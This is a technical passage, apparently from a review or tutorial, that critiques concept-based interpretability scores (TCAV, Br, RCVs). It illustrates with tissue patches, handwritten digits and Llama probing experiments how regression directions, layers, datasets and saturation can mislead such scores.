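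The factor p(1 − p) may contribute to the disagreement. It gives the largest sensitivities to patches with a tumour probability near 0.5, so a minority of patches with uncertain predictions could determine the mean, while the majority with confident predictions determine TCAV. Using logits would remove the factor and test this explanation.

Neither Br nor TCAV is a good summary here. Pathologists expect larger nuclei to count towards a tumour. Someone who saw only Br might conclude that the network uses nuclear size this way, while someone who saw only TCAV might conclude the opposite. A nearly flat PDP that averages rising and falling ICE curves has much the same problem. The obvious remedy, also similar, is to plot the sensitivities of all the patches and find out what distinguishes the positive ones.

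### Consistency and size of effect

Within a concept, Br gives large sensitivities more weight than small ones. The 2020 paper's claim that Br adds information about the magnitude of a concept's influence is true only in this sense. If every sensitivity of a concept shrinks by a factor of a thousand, the mean and the standard deviation shrink by the same factor, so Br stays the same.

A weak effect can therefore have a much higher score than a strong one. Sensitivities of 0.010, 0.011 and 0.012 have a mean of 0.011 and a standard deviation of 0.001. With an R² of 0.8, Br is 8.8. This is about five times the score of 1.79 in the earlier example, though the average effect is 85 times smaller. Br measures how consistent the effect is across images and how well the RCV fits.

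If all the sensitivities are equal, their standard deviation is zero and Br is infinite, as Graziani and colleagues mention. This is awkward because a concept with exactly the same effect on every image is the easiest kind to describe.

Switching between probabilities and logits can also change Br. Suppose the sensitivities of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.4 are for logits, and the three images have probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99. The sensitivities for the probability are then 0.15, 0.072 and 0.014, which reverses the order of the images and lowers Br from 1.79 to 0.92.

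### Zeros and ones

Graziani and colleagues also tested the scores on a network that classifies handwritten digits as zeros or ones. Its single output is the probability of a one.

| Concept | R² | TCAV | Br |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 0.95 | 0 | −1.0 |
| Eccentricity | 0.91 | 1.0 | 0.92 |
| Perimeter | 0.91 | 0 | −0.92 |

The signs are as expected, since a one is long and thin while a zero has a larger area and a longer outline. TCAV picks up all three concepts, although Graziani and colleagues write that it identifies only eccentricity as relevant, whereas Br identifies all three. A TCAV of 0 is as strong a result as a TCAV of 1, because it means that no image had a positive sensitivity, and the test against 0.5 treats the two scores alike. TCAV would also be 0 if every sensitivity were exactly zero, but the negative Br scores rule that out here.

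In fact, TCAV could hardly have given anything but 0 or 1 in this test. The network has one hidden layer, which feeds its activations a directly into a single sigmoid output. (The sigmoid is the S-shaped function that turns a logit into a probability.) With output weights w and a constant b, the logit is w · a + b, so the sensitivity of an image is

S = p(1 − p) × (w · v).

Only p differs between images, and p(1 − p) is always positive, so all the sensitivities have the same sign as w · v. TCAV is 1 if w · v is positive and 0 otherwise.

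Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026), in *E-TCAV*, prove the corresponding theorem for logits, whose sensitivity is w · v for every image. The theorem applies to many image networks, because they end with an average pooling layer that feeds the class logits directly. Using photographs of faces, Aslam and colleagues tested how neckties affected the score for "not blond" in three networks. At the average pooling layer, TCAV was 1.000 in all three, with no variation over 30 CAVs. They also use the theorem to save time, since one multiplication of w and v replaces the gradients for all the images. This cut TCAV's computing time by between 13 and 32 per cent, depending on the network and the layer it replaced.

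At such a layer, half of all random directions also have a TCAV of 1, so a single score of 1 is weak evidence that the network uses the concept. Agreement among 30 separately trained CAVs is much better evidence that the direction is not random.

Br has a similar problem. Dividing the mean by the standard deviation cancels the factor w · v except for its sign, so the ratio has the same size for every concept. After scaling, the absolute value of Br is the concept's R² divided by the largest R². For eccentricity and perimeter this would be 0.91/0.95 = 0.96, close to the published 0.92. In this test, Br therefore adds little to R² beyond a plus or minus sign. A concept direction almost perpendicular to w barely affects the output, but it would score as high as a parallel one with the same R². With logits, every concept that has any effect would have an infinite Br.

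The digit test shows that the method gets the direction of an effect right in a simple case, but it cannot show that Br ranks concepts by importance.

### Change per unit of the concept

An analyst can start from the sensitivities to estimate the size of an effect, but their unit is hard to interpret. Because the RCV has length 1, S is the change in output per unit of distance in activation space. It isn't obvious whether one unit corresponds to a slightly larger nucleus or an enormous one, and the answer differs between concepts and layers.

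The regression weights contain the missing information. In the previous section's example the weights were (3, 4), with length 5, so a step of length 1 along the RCV raises the predicted nucleus area by 5 units. Raising it by one unit takes a step of length 1/5. In general,

change in output per unit of concept = S / (length of the unnormalized weights).

The three sensitivities become 0.12, 0.16 and 0.28 per unit of area, with an average of 0.19. If the output is a probability and the area is in square micrometres, an analyst could report that the tumour probability rises at an average rate of 0.19 per square micrometre. Multiplying each concept's average sensitivity by the standard deviation of its measure makes concepts with different units comparable.

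These figures depend on the regression. Ridge regression shortens the weight vector, from 5 to 3.9 in the previous section's example, and dividing by a smaller length makes the effect look larger. The figures are also slopes, so they hold only for small changes, since a probability cannot keep rising by 0.19 for every extra square micrometre. Even so, a doctor would learn more from seeing the average change per unit, its spread and R² separately than from Br, which combines them.

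### Scores that depend on the other concepts

Scaling always gives one concept a score of 1 or −1, even if none of the concepts matters. Graziani and colleagues argue that dividing by the maximum allows a fair comparison between concepts, and that a score near 1 or −1 counts as large if the set of concepts is reasonably big.

Among the breast tissue scores, texture correlation has the largest absolute value, so the other three scores are fractions of it. If the researchers had left it out, ASM would have scored −1 instead of −0.53, contrast 0.51 instead of 0.27 and area 0.19 instead of 0.10, even though the network's response to contrast would have been the same.

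For this reason, scaled scores from different studies are not comparable. Graziani and colleagues suggest using Br to compare how different networks use the same diagnostic factors, but that comparison would require unscaled scores. Even unscaled scores might differ between two networks only because one network's sensitivities vary more from patch to patch.

### Other scores

Slopes from different layers are also hard to compare. Along a random direction in a space with m dimensions, the typical slope is the gradient's length divided by √m. That is 1/8 of the length for a layer with 64 pooled channels and about 1/45 for one with 2,048.

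Yeche and colleagues developed the UBS score for radiomic features to handle high-dimensional layers. According to *Explainable deep learning models in medical image analysis* (2020), UBS stands for uniform unit ball surface sampling. The name suggests that it compares the concept's direction with directions drawn at random from the surface of a unit ball. *Transparency of Deep Neural Networks for Medical Image Analysis* (2021) describes UBS as independent of the layer, unlike TCAV and Br.

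Some alternatives do not rely on a slope at a single point. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) lists several:

- The concept causal effect is the difference in the prediction when someone switches a yes-or-no concept on or off in the input. This measures a real change in the input, but it requires a way to edit the concept without altering anything else.
- ConceptSHAP treats the concepts as players in a cooperative game and divides the credit among them, as SHAP does with features.
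- Another score replaces the gradient with integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a path from a neutral input to the actual one, and projects the result onto the concept's direction. It should suffer less from the tiny slopes of confident predictions.

### Retinas, mammograms and later work

For retinopathy of prematurity, Graziani and colleagues found that the curvature, diameter and tortuosity of the blood vessels were all relevant to the network's classification. This is reassuring, but the way they selected the concepts made it likely. They suggest using the method on borderline cases and on the network's mistakes, where a doctor would most want an explanation. The 2020 paper gives no relevance scores for this disease.

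Yeche and colleagues applied RCVs to mammogram patches, in networks that classify masses and calcifications (small calcium deposits). They used UBS to identify which radiomic features were important to the predictions and to compare them across layers. This links a deep network to the older models that use radiomic features directly.

Few relevance scores for RCVs appear to have been published so far, and most come from medical imaging. Recent work, including papers by Aslam and colleagues and by Wenkmann and Garreau, deals with vectors for yes-or-no concepts, but the theorem about directly connected outputs holds for any direction, including an RCV.

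Some of the researchers who developed RCVs later proposed a method that finds directions in the activations without a list of concepts or measures of them. *Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition*, by Graziani, O’Mahony and colleagues, argues that choosing the concepts in advance biases the explanation towards what the user expects. The new method avoids this bias, but a person then has to work out what each direction represents.

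## Whether the fitted direction is the concept

A sensitivity score is meaningful only if moving activations along the RCV amounts to increasing the concept. The regression does not guarantee this. It finds the weights that best predict the concept from the activations, and their direction can differ from the direction in which activations move when the concept changes.

### What a step along the vector changes

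Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, describe the problem with two channels of brain data, and the same example works for a layer with two activations. Let c be the concept and d a distractor, meaning variation that is unrelated to c but mixed with it:

a₁ = c + d and a₂ = d.

In a tissue network, c might be nucleus area and d the darkness of the stain. The regression recovers c exactly as a₁ − a₂, so R² is 1 and the RCV is (1, −1)/√2. But if the nuclei grow and the stain stays the same, only a₁ changes, so the activations move along (1, 0), at 45 degrees to the RCV.

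Suppose the network's output is a₂, so nucleus area has no effect on it. The gradient is (0, 1), and the sensitivity along the RCV is −0.71 for every image. TCAV is therefore 0, and an analyst would conclude that larger nuclei consistently lower the output.

The negative score comes from the distractor. A step of (0.5, −0.5) along the RCV raises the predicted area, a₁ − a₂, by one unit, but it also makes the stain, a₂, half a unit lighter, which changes the output. The opposite error occurs if the output is a₁ + a₂. An extra unit of area then raises the output by 1, but the slope along the RCV is zero because the lighter stain cancels the effect.

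The second activation is a suppressor variable, like clothing weight in the earlier PDP example. In the PDP, that feature at least had the correct label. With an RCV, the analyst gives the concept's name to the whole direction, including the part that only cancels noise.

A linear classifier can even give its largest weight to a channel that is almost uncorrelated with the class. In another example by Haufe and colleagues, the first channel had a correlation of 0.83 with the class and the second had 0.04. The best linear classifier reached a correlation of 0.92 by giving the second channel twice the weight of the first. For a single concept, the weights generally match the concept's direction only if the channels are uncorrelated and have equal variance. This is unlikely in a layer whose units respond to overlapping patterns.

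### Turning the regression round

The remedy is to predict the activations from the concept instead of the concept from the activations:

pattern = Cov(a, c) / Var(c).

Each entry of the new vector is the slope from regressing one activation on the concept alone. In the example, a₁ rises by one for each unit of c, and a₂ does not change on average, so the vector is (1, 0), as it should be. Haufe and colleagues call this vector an activation pattern and the original regression weights a filter.

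An analyst who has fitted an RCV by least squares can convert it by multiplying its weights by the covariance matrix of the activations. If c and d both have variance 1, then a₁ has variance 2, a₂ has variance 1, and their covariance is 1. The weights (1, −1) become (2 − 1, 1 − 1) = (1, 0).

The pattern's entries give the change in each activation per unit of the concept, so multiplying the pattern by the gradient gives the change in output per unit of the concept. For the output a₂, this change is zero, whereas dividing the sensitivity by the length of the regression weights, as in the previous section, gives −0.5.

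Ridge regression gives a direction between the two. With 100 examples and the same variances, a penalty of λ = 100 changes the RCV's direction from (1, −1) to (2, −1), and λ = 900 changes it to (10, −1). As λ grows further, the RCV approaches the pattern. The penalty therefore affects both what the vector represents and how stable it is.

### Tests against known directions

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) compared patterns with classifier weights for yes-or-no concepts in *Navigating Neural Space*. For these concepts, the pattern is the average activation of the examples with the concept minus the average of those without it. To get true directions for comparison, they added timestamps to photographs of skin lesions, brightened X-rays of children's hands and swapped the body parts of computer-generated birds. The true direction for each image is the difference between its activations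 with and without the edit.

The pattern was closer to the true direction than a standard classifier's weights were in every convolutional layer of the VGG16 network, on all three datasets. The classifier's weights were better at separating images with the concept from images without it, which is what the classifier is trained to do.

The birds also allowed a test of TCAV. Each class had one defining part, such as a yellow beak of a certain shape, and all the other parts were random. An accurate network had to use the defining part, so the TCAV score should have been far from 0.5. The score was as far from 0.5 as possible in all three networks when computed with patterns, but closer to 0.5 in two of them when computed with classifier weights.

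Pahde and colleagues then used the vectors to correct networks that had learned a shortcut. In the training data, timestamps appeared only on melanomas and extra brightness only in one age group. The team trained the networks further while penalizing sensitivity along the vector, which should stop a network from relying on the shortcut if the vector correctly represents the misleading feature. The table shows VGG16's accuracy when every test image contained that feature.

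| Vector in the penalty | Brightened X-rays | Timestamped skin photographs |
|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Lasso regression | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Ridge regression | 0.61 | 0.31 |
| Logistic regression | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| Support vector machine | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| Pattern | 0.75 | 0.69 |

After the correction, VGG16's accuracy on normal skin photographs fell only slightly, from 0.82 to 0.80. With a second network, ResNet18, the pattern again gave the highest accuracy on timestamped photographs, at 0.73 against at most 0.60 for the other vectors, but accuracy on normal ones fell from 0.84 to 0.76. On the X-rays, logistic regression did better than the pattern, with 0.74 against 0.67. Pahde and colleagues suspect that useful signals were correlated with the direction they penalized.

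They leave concepts with more than two values to future work. The covariance formula applies to continuous measures such as nucleus area, but it might improve an RCV more or less than it improved these vectors.

*Concept Boundary Vectors* (Walker, 2024) compares vectors by how steeply they change the output. For pairs of handwritten digits, Walker built a vector from examples on either side of the boundary between the two digits. In almost all cases, it raised the target digit's logit more steeply than the classifier's vector did. Steepness is weaker evidence than a comparison with a known direction, because the output rises most steeply along the gradient, which can be computed without any concept.

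### Reading a concept and changing it

The regression direction is still the right one for reading a concept out of the activations. In the example, a₁ − a₂ gives the nucleus area exactly. Reading along the pattern gives a₁, which mixes area with stain and has an R² of only 0.5 if the two vary equally. The regression is therefore the right choice for flagging images with large nuclei or checking whether a layer contains information about nucleus size. Haufe and colleagues make the same distinction for brain data. A device that lets a paralysed patient communicate needs accurate readings, while a surgeon deciding where to cut needs to know where a signal comes from.

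Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, treat the two vectors as a pair. The decoding direction measures how much of a concept is present in each part of an image, and the encoding direction describes how the activations change with the concept. Their method learns both without labelled examples of the concepts.

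They use each pair of decoding and encoding directions to explain individual predictions. The decoding direction gives the amount of the concept in an image patch relative to a neutral baseline. The slope of the class score along the encoding direction measures how much that concept matters for the class. Multiplying the two gives the patch's contribution to the class score through that concept. An analyst could combine the RCV and the pattern for nucleus area in the same way to estimate how much the large nuclei in one image raised its tumour score.

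### Concepts that rise and fall together

Even an accurate direction may correspond to more than one concept. In the network that tells zeros from ones, Graziani and colleagues found that the RCVs for perimeter and eccentricity were 174 degrees apart, so a step towards a longer outline is almost exactly a step towards a rounder shape. The Br scores of −0.92 for perimeter and 0.92 for eccentricity are therefore closer to one finding than two. The network might use either property, or something else that distinguishes the digits, such as the hole in the zero.

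In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues call this problem entanglement and define it for yes-or-no concepts. The vector for stripes is entangled with red if its dot product with an image's activations is higher for every image containing red than for every image without red. A TCAV score labelled "stripes" then also includes the effect of red. For an RCV, a natural equivalent would be a strong correlation between the dot products for one concept's vector and the measure of another concept.

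Nicolson and colleagues recommend checking whether the vectors of related concepts are as similar as expected. They list the 2020 paper by Graziani and colleagues among the studies that could have benefited from this check.

For RCVs, however, the angle alone can give a wrong idea of how two concepts are related. In the example with area and stain, the two properties are independent, but their RCVs, (0.71, −0.71) and (0, 1), are 135 degrees apart. Conversely, if a₁ is one concept and a₂ is another, their RCVs are at right angles however strongly the concepts are correlated. The analyst should therefore also check the correlation between the concept measures.

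This second case also shows a weakness of the pattern. Suppose a₁ = c₁ and a₂ = c₂, where both concepts have variance 1 and their correlation is ρ. The pattern of c₁ is then (1, ρ), because a₂ is correlated with c₁. If the output is a₂, using the pattern gives c₁ an effect of ρ, although c₁ has no effect on the output. Using the RCV, which is (1, 0), correctly gives zero. An M plot has the same error as the pattern.

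Doumanoglou and colleagues encountered this with mutually exclusive concepts. A patch that shows a car usually does not show a tree, so the pattern for "car" partly means "less tree". To fix this, they compute the covariance only from patches that contain the concept. They tested this on artificial data with eight activations, three mutually exclusive concepts and two distractors. Using only those patches recovered the true directions, and did so more reliably than using all the patches. The method only works for concepts that are either present or absent.

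Joint regression is more suitable for continuous measures. The analyst predicts each activation from all the concept measures together, so each coefficient describes a change in one concept with the others held fixed. In the example with c₁ and c₂, this gives the correct directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1). *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (2026) uses joint regression on a network that must keep a count as it reads a sequence. The regression predicts the activations from the count and several other known properties of the input, and the researchers then shift the activations along the coefficients for the count. They caution that this does not guarantee that only the network's internal count changes.

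Joint regression can adjust only for concepts that someone has measured, and its coefficients become imprecise when two measures are almost perfectly correlated. At a correlation of 0.99, the standard error of each coefficient is about seven times what it would be if the measures were uncorrelated. More examples of the same kind reduce this error only slowly, so it helps more to add examples that weaken the correlation. For tissue, the analyst could add patches with large, pale nuclei and patches with small, dark ones until size and darkness are no longer correlated. For digits, someone could draw zeros with wavy outlines, which lengthen the perimeter without making the shape more elongated.

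### Concepts that the network does not use

A high R² does not show that the network uses a concept. It may not even be good evidence of what the layer encodes, because a flexible enough regression can succeed by memorizing its training data.

Researchers use control tasks to check for memorization. In a language model, they might assign each word in the vocabulary a random number, use that number wherever the word occurs, and fit the same regression to these numbers. If the regression predicts them almost as well as it predicts the real concept, its success probably depends more on the identity of individual words than on any representation of the concept. Graziani and colleagues' regression on random numbers is a weaker check because every image gets a new number, so nothing memorized from the training images could help predict the numbers for new ones. Even when a regression passes a control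 task, the result shows only that the model's activations contain information about the concept.

To find out whether the network uses the information, researchers change the activations and run the remaining layers. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) describes two such interventions on a direction that distinguishes the languages a model is processing. One adds a multiple of the direction to the activations. The other, called ablation, removes the variation along the direction:

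new activations = a − ((a − μ) · v)v,

where μ is the average activation and v the direction with length 1. As a control, the researchers add random vectors of the same length as the steering step. If these change the output just as much, the effect comes from disturbing the network and not from the direction.

Unlike a sensitivity score, an intervention can show the effect of a large change. But large changes may produce activations that never occur naturally, which is the same extrapolation problem that PDPs have, now inside the network. An intervention also does not test whether the vector represents the concept it is named after. In the first example, with the output a₂, shifting the activations along the RCV does lower the output, which would seem to confirm that nucleus area matters. To catch the error, researchers need to know what the output should be after the concept changes.

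### Birth years in a language model

In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) used a case where the right answer is known. They gave the language model Llama-2-7B 8,000 prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19" and regressed the person's birth year on the 4,096 activations at the end of the name in layer 8. They call the results regression probes, but the fitting method is the same as for RCVs.

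The intervention used two people, for example one born in the 1920s and one born in the 1980s. It replaced the first person's activation along the fitted direction with the second person's and left everything else unchanged. If the model uses that direction for birth years, its prediction should move towards the 1980s.

The table compares least squares, ridge regression and a direction trained to make this exchange work. Emneby and colleagues scaled the birth years to have variance 1, so R² is 1 minus their mean squared error. The held-out values come from a separate fit on 80 per cent of the prompts.

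| Direction | R² on fitting data | R² on held-out data | Squared error in decades after the exchange | Angle to the trained direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.93 | 0.62 | 13.7 | 85° |
| Ridge regression | 0.75 | 0.72 | 7.1 | 26° |
| Trained on exchanges | 0.31 | – | 6.4 | 0° |

The error is also 13.7 without any exchange, so the least-squares direction had practically no effect on the output. The direction that worked best had the lowest R².

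Emneby and colleagues explain the failure by rewriting the activations in terms of their principal components, which are uncorrelated. The weight of a component in the regression is

weight = covariance with the target / (variance of the component + λ/n).

Without a penalty, a component that hardly varies can get a large weight from a tiny accidental covariance with the target. With 10,000 examples and a target of variance 1, an irrelevant component with a standard deviation of 0.001 typically gets a weight of about 10, while one with a standard deviation of 1 gets about 0.01. A penalty of λ = 100 reduces the first weight to about 0.001 and barely changes the second.

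The sensitivity score would not reveal this problem, because it measures the slope per unit of distance. Different people's activations had a standard deviation of only about 0.14 along the least-squares direction, compared with 2.0 along the ridge direction, so even a steep slope may have little effect on real predictions. Multiplying the sensitivity by the standard deviation of the activations along the vector would help correct for this.

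Ridge regression had the higher held-out R² here, but the method with the higher held-out R² can also find the wrong direction. Emneby and colleagues repeated the test with a small network trained on sequences from a known random process, for which the correct prediction can always be computed. Least squares had about a tenth of the squared error of ridge regression on held-out sequences, but shifting the activations along the least-squares directions had almost no effect on the output. They therefore recommend choosing λ by how well the direction works in interventions, whereas Graziani and colleagues compared penalties by R².

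In Llama, the exchanges worked less well again once the penalty λ became too large. The ridge direction approaches the pattern as λ grows, so the pattern is probably not the best direction here either, perhaps because it includes other properties correlated with birth year. The evidence comes from one language model, and even the best ridge direction removed only about half of the error.

### Verbs that prefer one construction

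English speakers can say "give the child the ball" or "give the ball to the child", and how strongly they prefer one form depends on the verb. Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026) tested whether three Llama models use this preference, called verb bias, in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*. They measured it as a number between 0 and 1, where 1 means the model always favors the version with "to".

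They first made steering vectors by averaging activations from contexts that repeated a verb in one of the two forms. Adding such a vector to the activations for a new sentence shifts the model's probabilities towards the form in the original contexts. The shift towards "to" is larger if the vector comes from a verb biased towards "to".

Zhou and colleagues then fitted a regression that predicts verb bias from 50 principal components of the steering vectors, and moved each vector just far enough to give a chosen predicted value. When they changed every bias b to 1 − b, the relationship between a verb's original bias and the shift reversed. When they set all the biases to 0 or all to 1, the differences between verbs largely disappeared. These results are much stronger evidence than a high R², because the output changed as predicted across a range of values.

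Zhou and colleagues describe their method as intervention on continuous variables and do not present the direction as an RCV. The direction is also closer to a pattern than it first appears, because they scale the components to equal variance before the regression and undo the scaling after the edit. With least squares, this would make the edit a step along the covariance between the chosen components and the target. They use a related regression for values between 0 and 1, so the edit only approximates that step. The data include just 22 verbs, so the direction might also capture other properties that correlate with verb bias by chance.

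In a further experiment, Zhou and colleagues edited a measure of how surprising a verb's form was, given the verb's bias. From layer 15 of the largest model onwards, the edits shifted the output as predicted. When people or language models read actual sentences, a surprising form influences the next sentence more than an expected one. Adding the unedited steering vectors did not reproduce this effect, so the model was not using the information in the normal way, even though the information was present and editing it changed the output.

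## Dependence on the layer, the examples and linearity

To fit an RCV, an analyst chooses a layer and a set of images in which the concept has been measured, and assumes that the concept increases along a straight line through the activations. Other choices can give the same concept a different score in the same network. Most of the evidence comes from CAVs, the vectors that classifiers produce for yes-or-no concepts, and only some of it applies to RCVs.

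### Vectors from different layers

An analyst may label two vectors from different layers "stripes" even though they affect the network differently. Nicolson and colleagues devised a test for this. Let f be the part of the network that turns the earlier layer's activations a into the later layer's. A vector u in the earlier layer and a vector v in the later one are consistent if, for every input,

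f(a + u) = f(a) + v.

Adding u in the earlier layer then has exactly the same effect on the output as adding v in the later one.

This requires f(a + u) − f(a) to be the same for every activation a, which is unlikely in a nonlinear network. Many image networks use a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Raising its input from 2 to 3 raises the result by 1, but raising it from −3 to −2 changes nothing, so no single v fits both cases. Nicolson and colleagues prove that consistent vectors exist only if f is the sum of a linear function and a function that repeats at steps of u.

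The proof holds for any two vectors, including RCVs, but it rules out only exact agreement. Two slightly inconsistent vectors could still give similar scores. Nicolson and colleagues therefore also measured the mismatch between CAVs for stripes in ResNet-50, an image network, by taking small steps along the vectors. The mismatch was smaller than for CAVs trained on random images, but some remained even when they optimized the later layer's vector to match the earlier layer's.

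The TCAV scores from different layers sometimes contradicted each other. In a network trained on artificial images of coloured shapes, the CAV for crosses had a positive influence on the class "solid red squares" in one layer and a negative influence in the next. The classifiers for shapes were more than 93 per cent accurate in every layer tested, so poor accuracy does not explain this. According to the scores from one late layer of ResNet-50, stripes make "tiger" and "leopard" more likely, but according to the scores from earlier layers, these classes are not sensitive to stripes.

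To measure how often layers disagree, Nicolson and colleagues computed a score that is 1 if all the significant TCAV scores for a concept and class fall on the same side of the chance level, and 0 if they split evenly. The score averaged 0.84 for the artificial images and 0.87 for photographs. But 23 per cent of the concept-class pairs for the artificial images, and 14 per cent for photographs, scored 0.5 or less. With eight layers, a score of 0.5 means that two layers disagree with the other six.

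Less is known about how often RCV scores change sign between layers. In the mammogram study that introduced the UBS score, the importance of the radiomic concepts varied from layer to layer. According to *Explainable deep learning models in medical image analysis*, the importance varied less in the SqueezeNet network than in a simpler baseline network.

The obvious precaution is to fit the vector in several layers and report all the scores. Scores that differ between layers are not necessarily wrong, because the layers may represent different aspects of a concept. Nicolson and colleagues generated images that strongly matched their vectors for "car". The images for early layers contained box-like shapes, while the images for later layers contained recognizable sections of cars.

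### Position in the image

If an analyst flattens a layer's activations into one list, each entry corresponds to a position in the image, so the fitted vector can depend on where the concept appears in the examples. To check this, Nicolson and colleagues reshape the vector into the layer's grid and compute the length of the part at each position. When they trained CAVs on images with stripes only on the left, these lengths were close to zero on the right.

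This can be useful. For the artificial class "striped triangles on the left", the TCAV score was high with the vector trained on stripes on the left, but often not significant with the one trained on stripes on the right. Comparing the two correctly showed that the network takes position into account.

More often, the dependence is an unintended effect of the examples. In a network that detects melanoma, the vector for dark borders around the photograph was concentrated along the top edge. Randomly flipping the example images made the classifier more accurate, but the vector remained lopsided. Even without such bias in the examples, single CAVs for stripes had patchy patterns that evened out only when 30 CAVs were averaged.

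All these tests used CAVs, but the same calculation applies to an RCV fitted on flattened activations, as in the 2018 study of breast tissue. If the larger nuclei in the 300 patches happened to lie mostly on the left, the RCV could give too much weight to that side. Flipping the patches is an easy remedy here too, because a flipped patch has the same mean nucleus area and doesn't need to be measured again.

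An RCV fitted on average-pooled activations gives a channel the same weight at every position, but the network's output can still respond differently to the channel at different positions. Suppose a channel has two positions, and the gradient of the output is 0.3 at the left one and −0.3 at the right one. A step along the pooled vector raises both activations equally, so the sensitivity is zero, although larger nuclei on the left would raise the output and larger nuclei on the right would lower it. The analyst can detect this by computing the slope at each position before adding the slopes. Max pooling gives no equivalent fixed direction in the full layer, because the largest activation can be at a different position in each image.

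### How the vector varies with the sample

A CAV depends on which random examples the analyst compares with the concept examples. Wenkmann and Garreau proved that, under mild conditions and with the concept examples fixed, the CAV approaches a limit as the number of random examples, N, grows. Its deviations from that limit follow a bell curve, and its variance falls as 1/N, so ten times as many random examples shrink the typical deviation by a factor of about 3.2. One of the conditions is that the random examples surround the average concept example in every direction.

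In the experiments, 50 CAVs were computed for each of several values of N between 10 and 300, and this was repeated ten times. The variance of the CAVs and the variance of a single image's sensitivity both fell roughly as predicted.

The fitting method also mattered. For a network that predicts people's incomes, subtracting the average activation of the random examples from that of the concept examples gave the most stable vectors for a given amount of computing time. For yes-or-no concepts, this difference is the activation pattern from the previous section, so the pattern has an advantage in stability as well as in meaning.

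An RCV needs no random images, so this source of variation disappears. But the limit in Wenkmann and Garreau's theorem still depends on the particular concept examples, and an RCV likewise depends on which images someone has measured. For ordinary least squares with n images and p activations, if the activations follow a bell curve and the linear model is correct, the variance of the weights is proportional to

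1/(n − p − 2).

This is close to 1/n only when n is much larger than p. With 64 pooled channels, going from 300 to 600 patches cuts the variance by a factor of about 2.3. With 256 channels the factor is about 8, because 300 patches is only slightly more than the number of channels. The formula does not apply when there are more activations than images, as is usual without pooling. Ridge regression reduces the variance but changes the direction.

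The pattern version of an RCV is easier to estimate. Each entry comes from a regression on the concept measure alone, so the entry's variance falls as 1/n however many activations the layer has. To check the stability of either version, the analyst can fit one vector to each half of the measured images and calculate the angle between the two. The angle slightly overstates the instability because each half is smaller than the full sample, but a large angle is still a clear sign that the estimate is unstable.

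### Choosing a different dataset

Adding examples from the same dataset cannot correct for differences between that dataset and the images the network normally sees. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) trained CAVs for 32 concepts on two public image collections, ADE20k and Pascal, using the same scene-recognition network. They compared the vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The table also gives each classifier's AUC, the chance that it ranks an image with the concept above one without it (50 per cent for guessing).

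| Concept | Cosine similarity | AUC on ADE20k (%) | AUC on Pascal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | 0.267 | 96.6 | 93.0 |
| Box | 0.086 | 83.0 | 80.1 |
| Pole | 0.059 | 89.0 | 79.3 |
| Bag | 0.006 | 79.4 | 75.4 |
| Rock | −0.024 | 92.6 | 82.8 |
| Average of all 32 | 0.087 | 92.0 | 88.1 |

The classifiers work well on both collections, but the two vectors for the same concept are almost at right angles. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that this is because the collections differ in content. Dogs, for example, appear in 12 per cent of the Pascal images and 0.5 per cent of the ADE20k images. They recommend using concept examples that resemble the network's training data.

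They did not test RCVs, but the distractor example from the previous section shows how the same thing can happen. In that example, the first activation was nucleus area plus stain darkness and the second was stain darkness alone. If the stain varies between slides, the RCV for area is (0.71, −0.71), because the regression subtracts the stain. If another laboratory stains every slide identically, the second activation is constant and the shortest weight vector that fits is (1, 0). The two RCVs are 45 degrees apart, although the network is the same and larger nuclei change its activations in the same way. For an output equal to the second activation, the sensitivity is −0.71 with the first laboratory's slides and zero with the second's. A low cosine similarity therefore does not prove that a layer represents the concept differently in the two datasets, because the two regressions may have had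 different distractors to cancel.

The original RCV study has such a mismatch. Graziani and colleagues trained the tumour network on lymph node samples, but the patches with outlined nuclei came from breast tissue. Healthy lymph nodes consist largely of small, dark immune cells, so nuclear size, texture and stain are probably related differently there than in breast tissue. An RCV fitted on lymph node patches might point in another direction.

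*Towards generating more interpretable counterfactuals via concept vectors* (2025) found more favourable results for chest X-rays. The study compared vectors for an enlarged heart across image batches and datasets, and concluded that they captured the condition rather than the peculiarities of one dataset. Chest X-rays may be an easier case than everyday photographs because they all show the same part of the body from similar angles.

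A CAV also depends on the examples without the concept. Nicolson and colleagues found that CAVs for medical concepts in the melanoma network were only 50 to 65 per cent accurate when trained with random images for comparison. Using images that experts had labelled as lacking the concept raised the accuracy to between 60 and 75 per cent. But the vectors for regular and irregular blood vessels then became more similar to each other than to those of other concepts, probably because they shared comparison images. Nicolson and colleagues did not trust the resulting TCAV scores. An RCV avoids this problem by using one set of images with a range of measured values, although that range still has to cover the values of interest.

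### Saturation

A sensitivity score is a slope, so it describes only a small step from the current activations. Suppose t is the amount of a concept in an image and the network's log-odds for "tumour" are 4t − 6. The probability follows from the sigmoid function:

| Amount of concept, t | Log-odds | Probability | Slope of the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.002 | 0.01 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
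| 3 | 6 | 0.998 | 0.01 |

For an image with t = 3, the concept determined the prediction, since the tumour probability would be 0.002 without it. But the sensitivity is only 0.01, because the curve is almost flat at that point, while the average slope between t = 0 and t = 3 is 0.33. Sensitivity can understate a concept's effect in this way for both CAVs and RCVs, including in the 2018 breast tissue scores, which are based on slopes of a probability.

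Using log-odds solves the problem here because their slope is 4 everywhere. But saturation can also occur inside the network. If the log-odds rise from −6 to 6 as t goes from 0 to 1 and then stay at 6, their slope at t = 3 is zero. If every tumour image has t above 1, the mean sensitivity and TCAV are both zero, just as they would be if the network did not use the concept.

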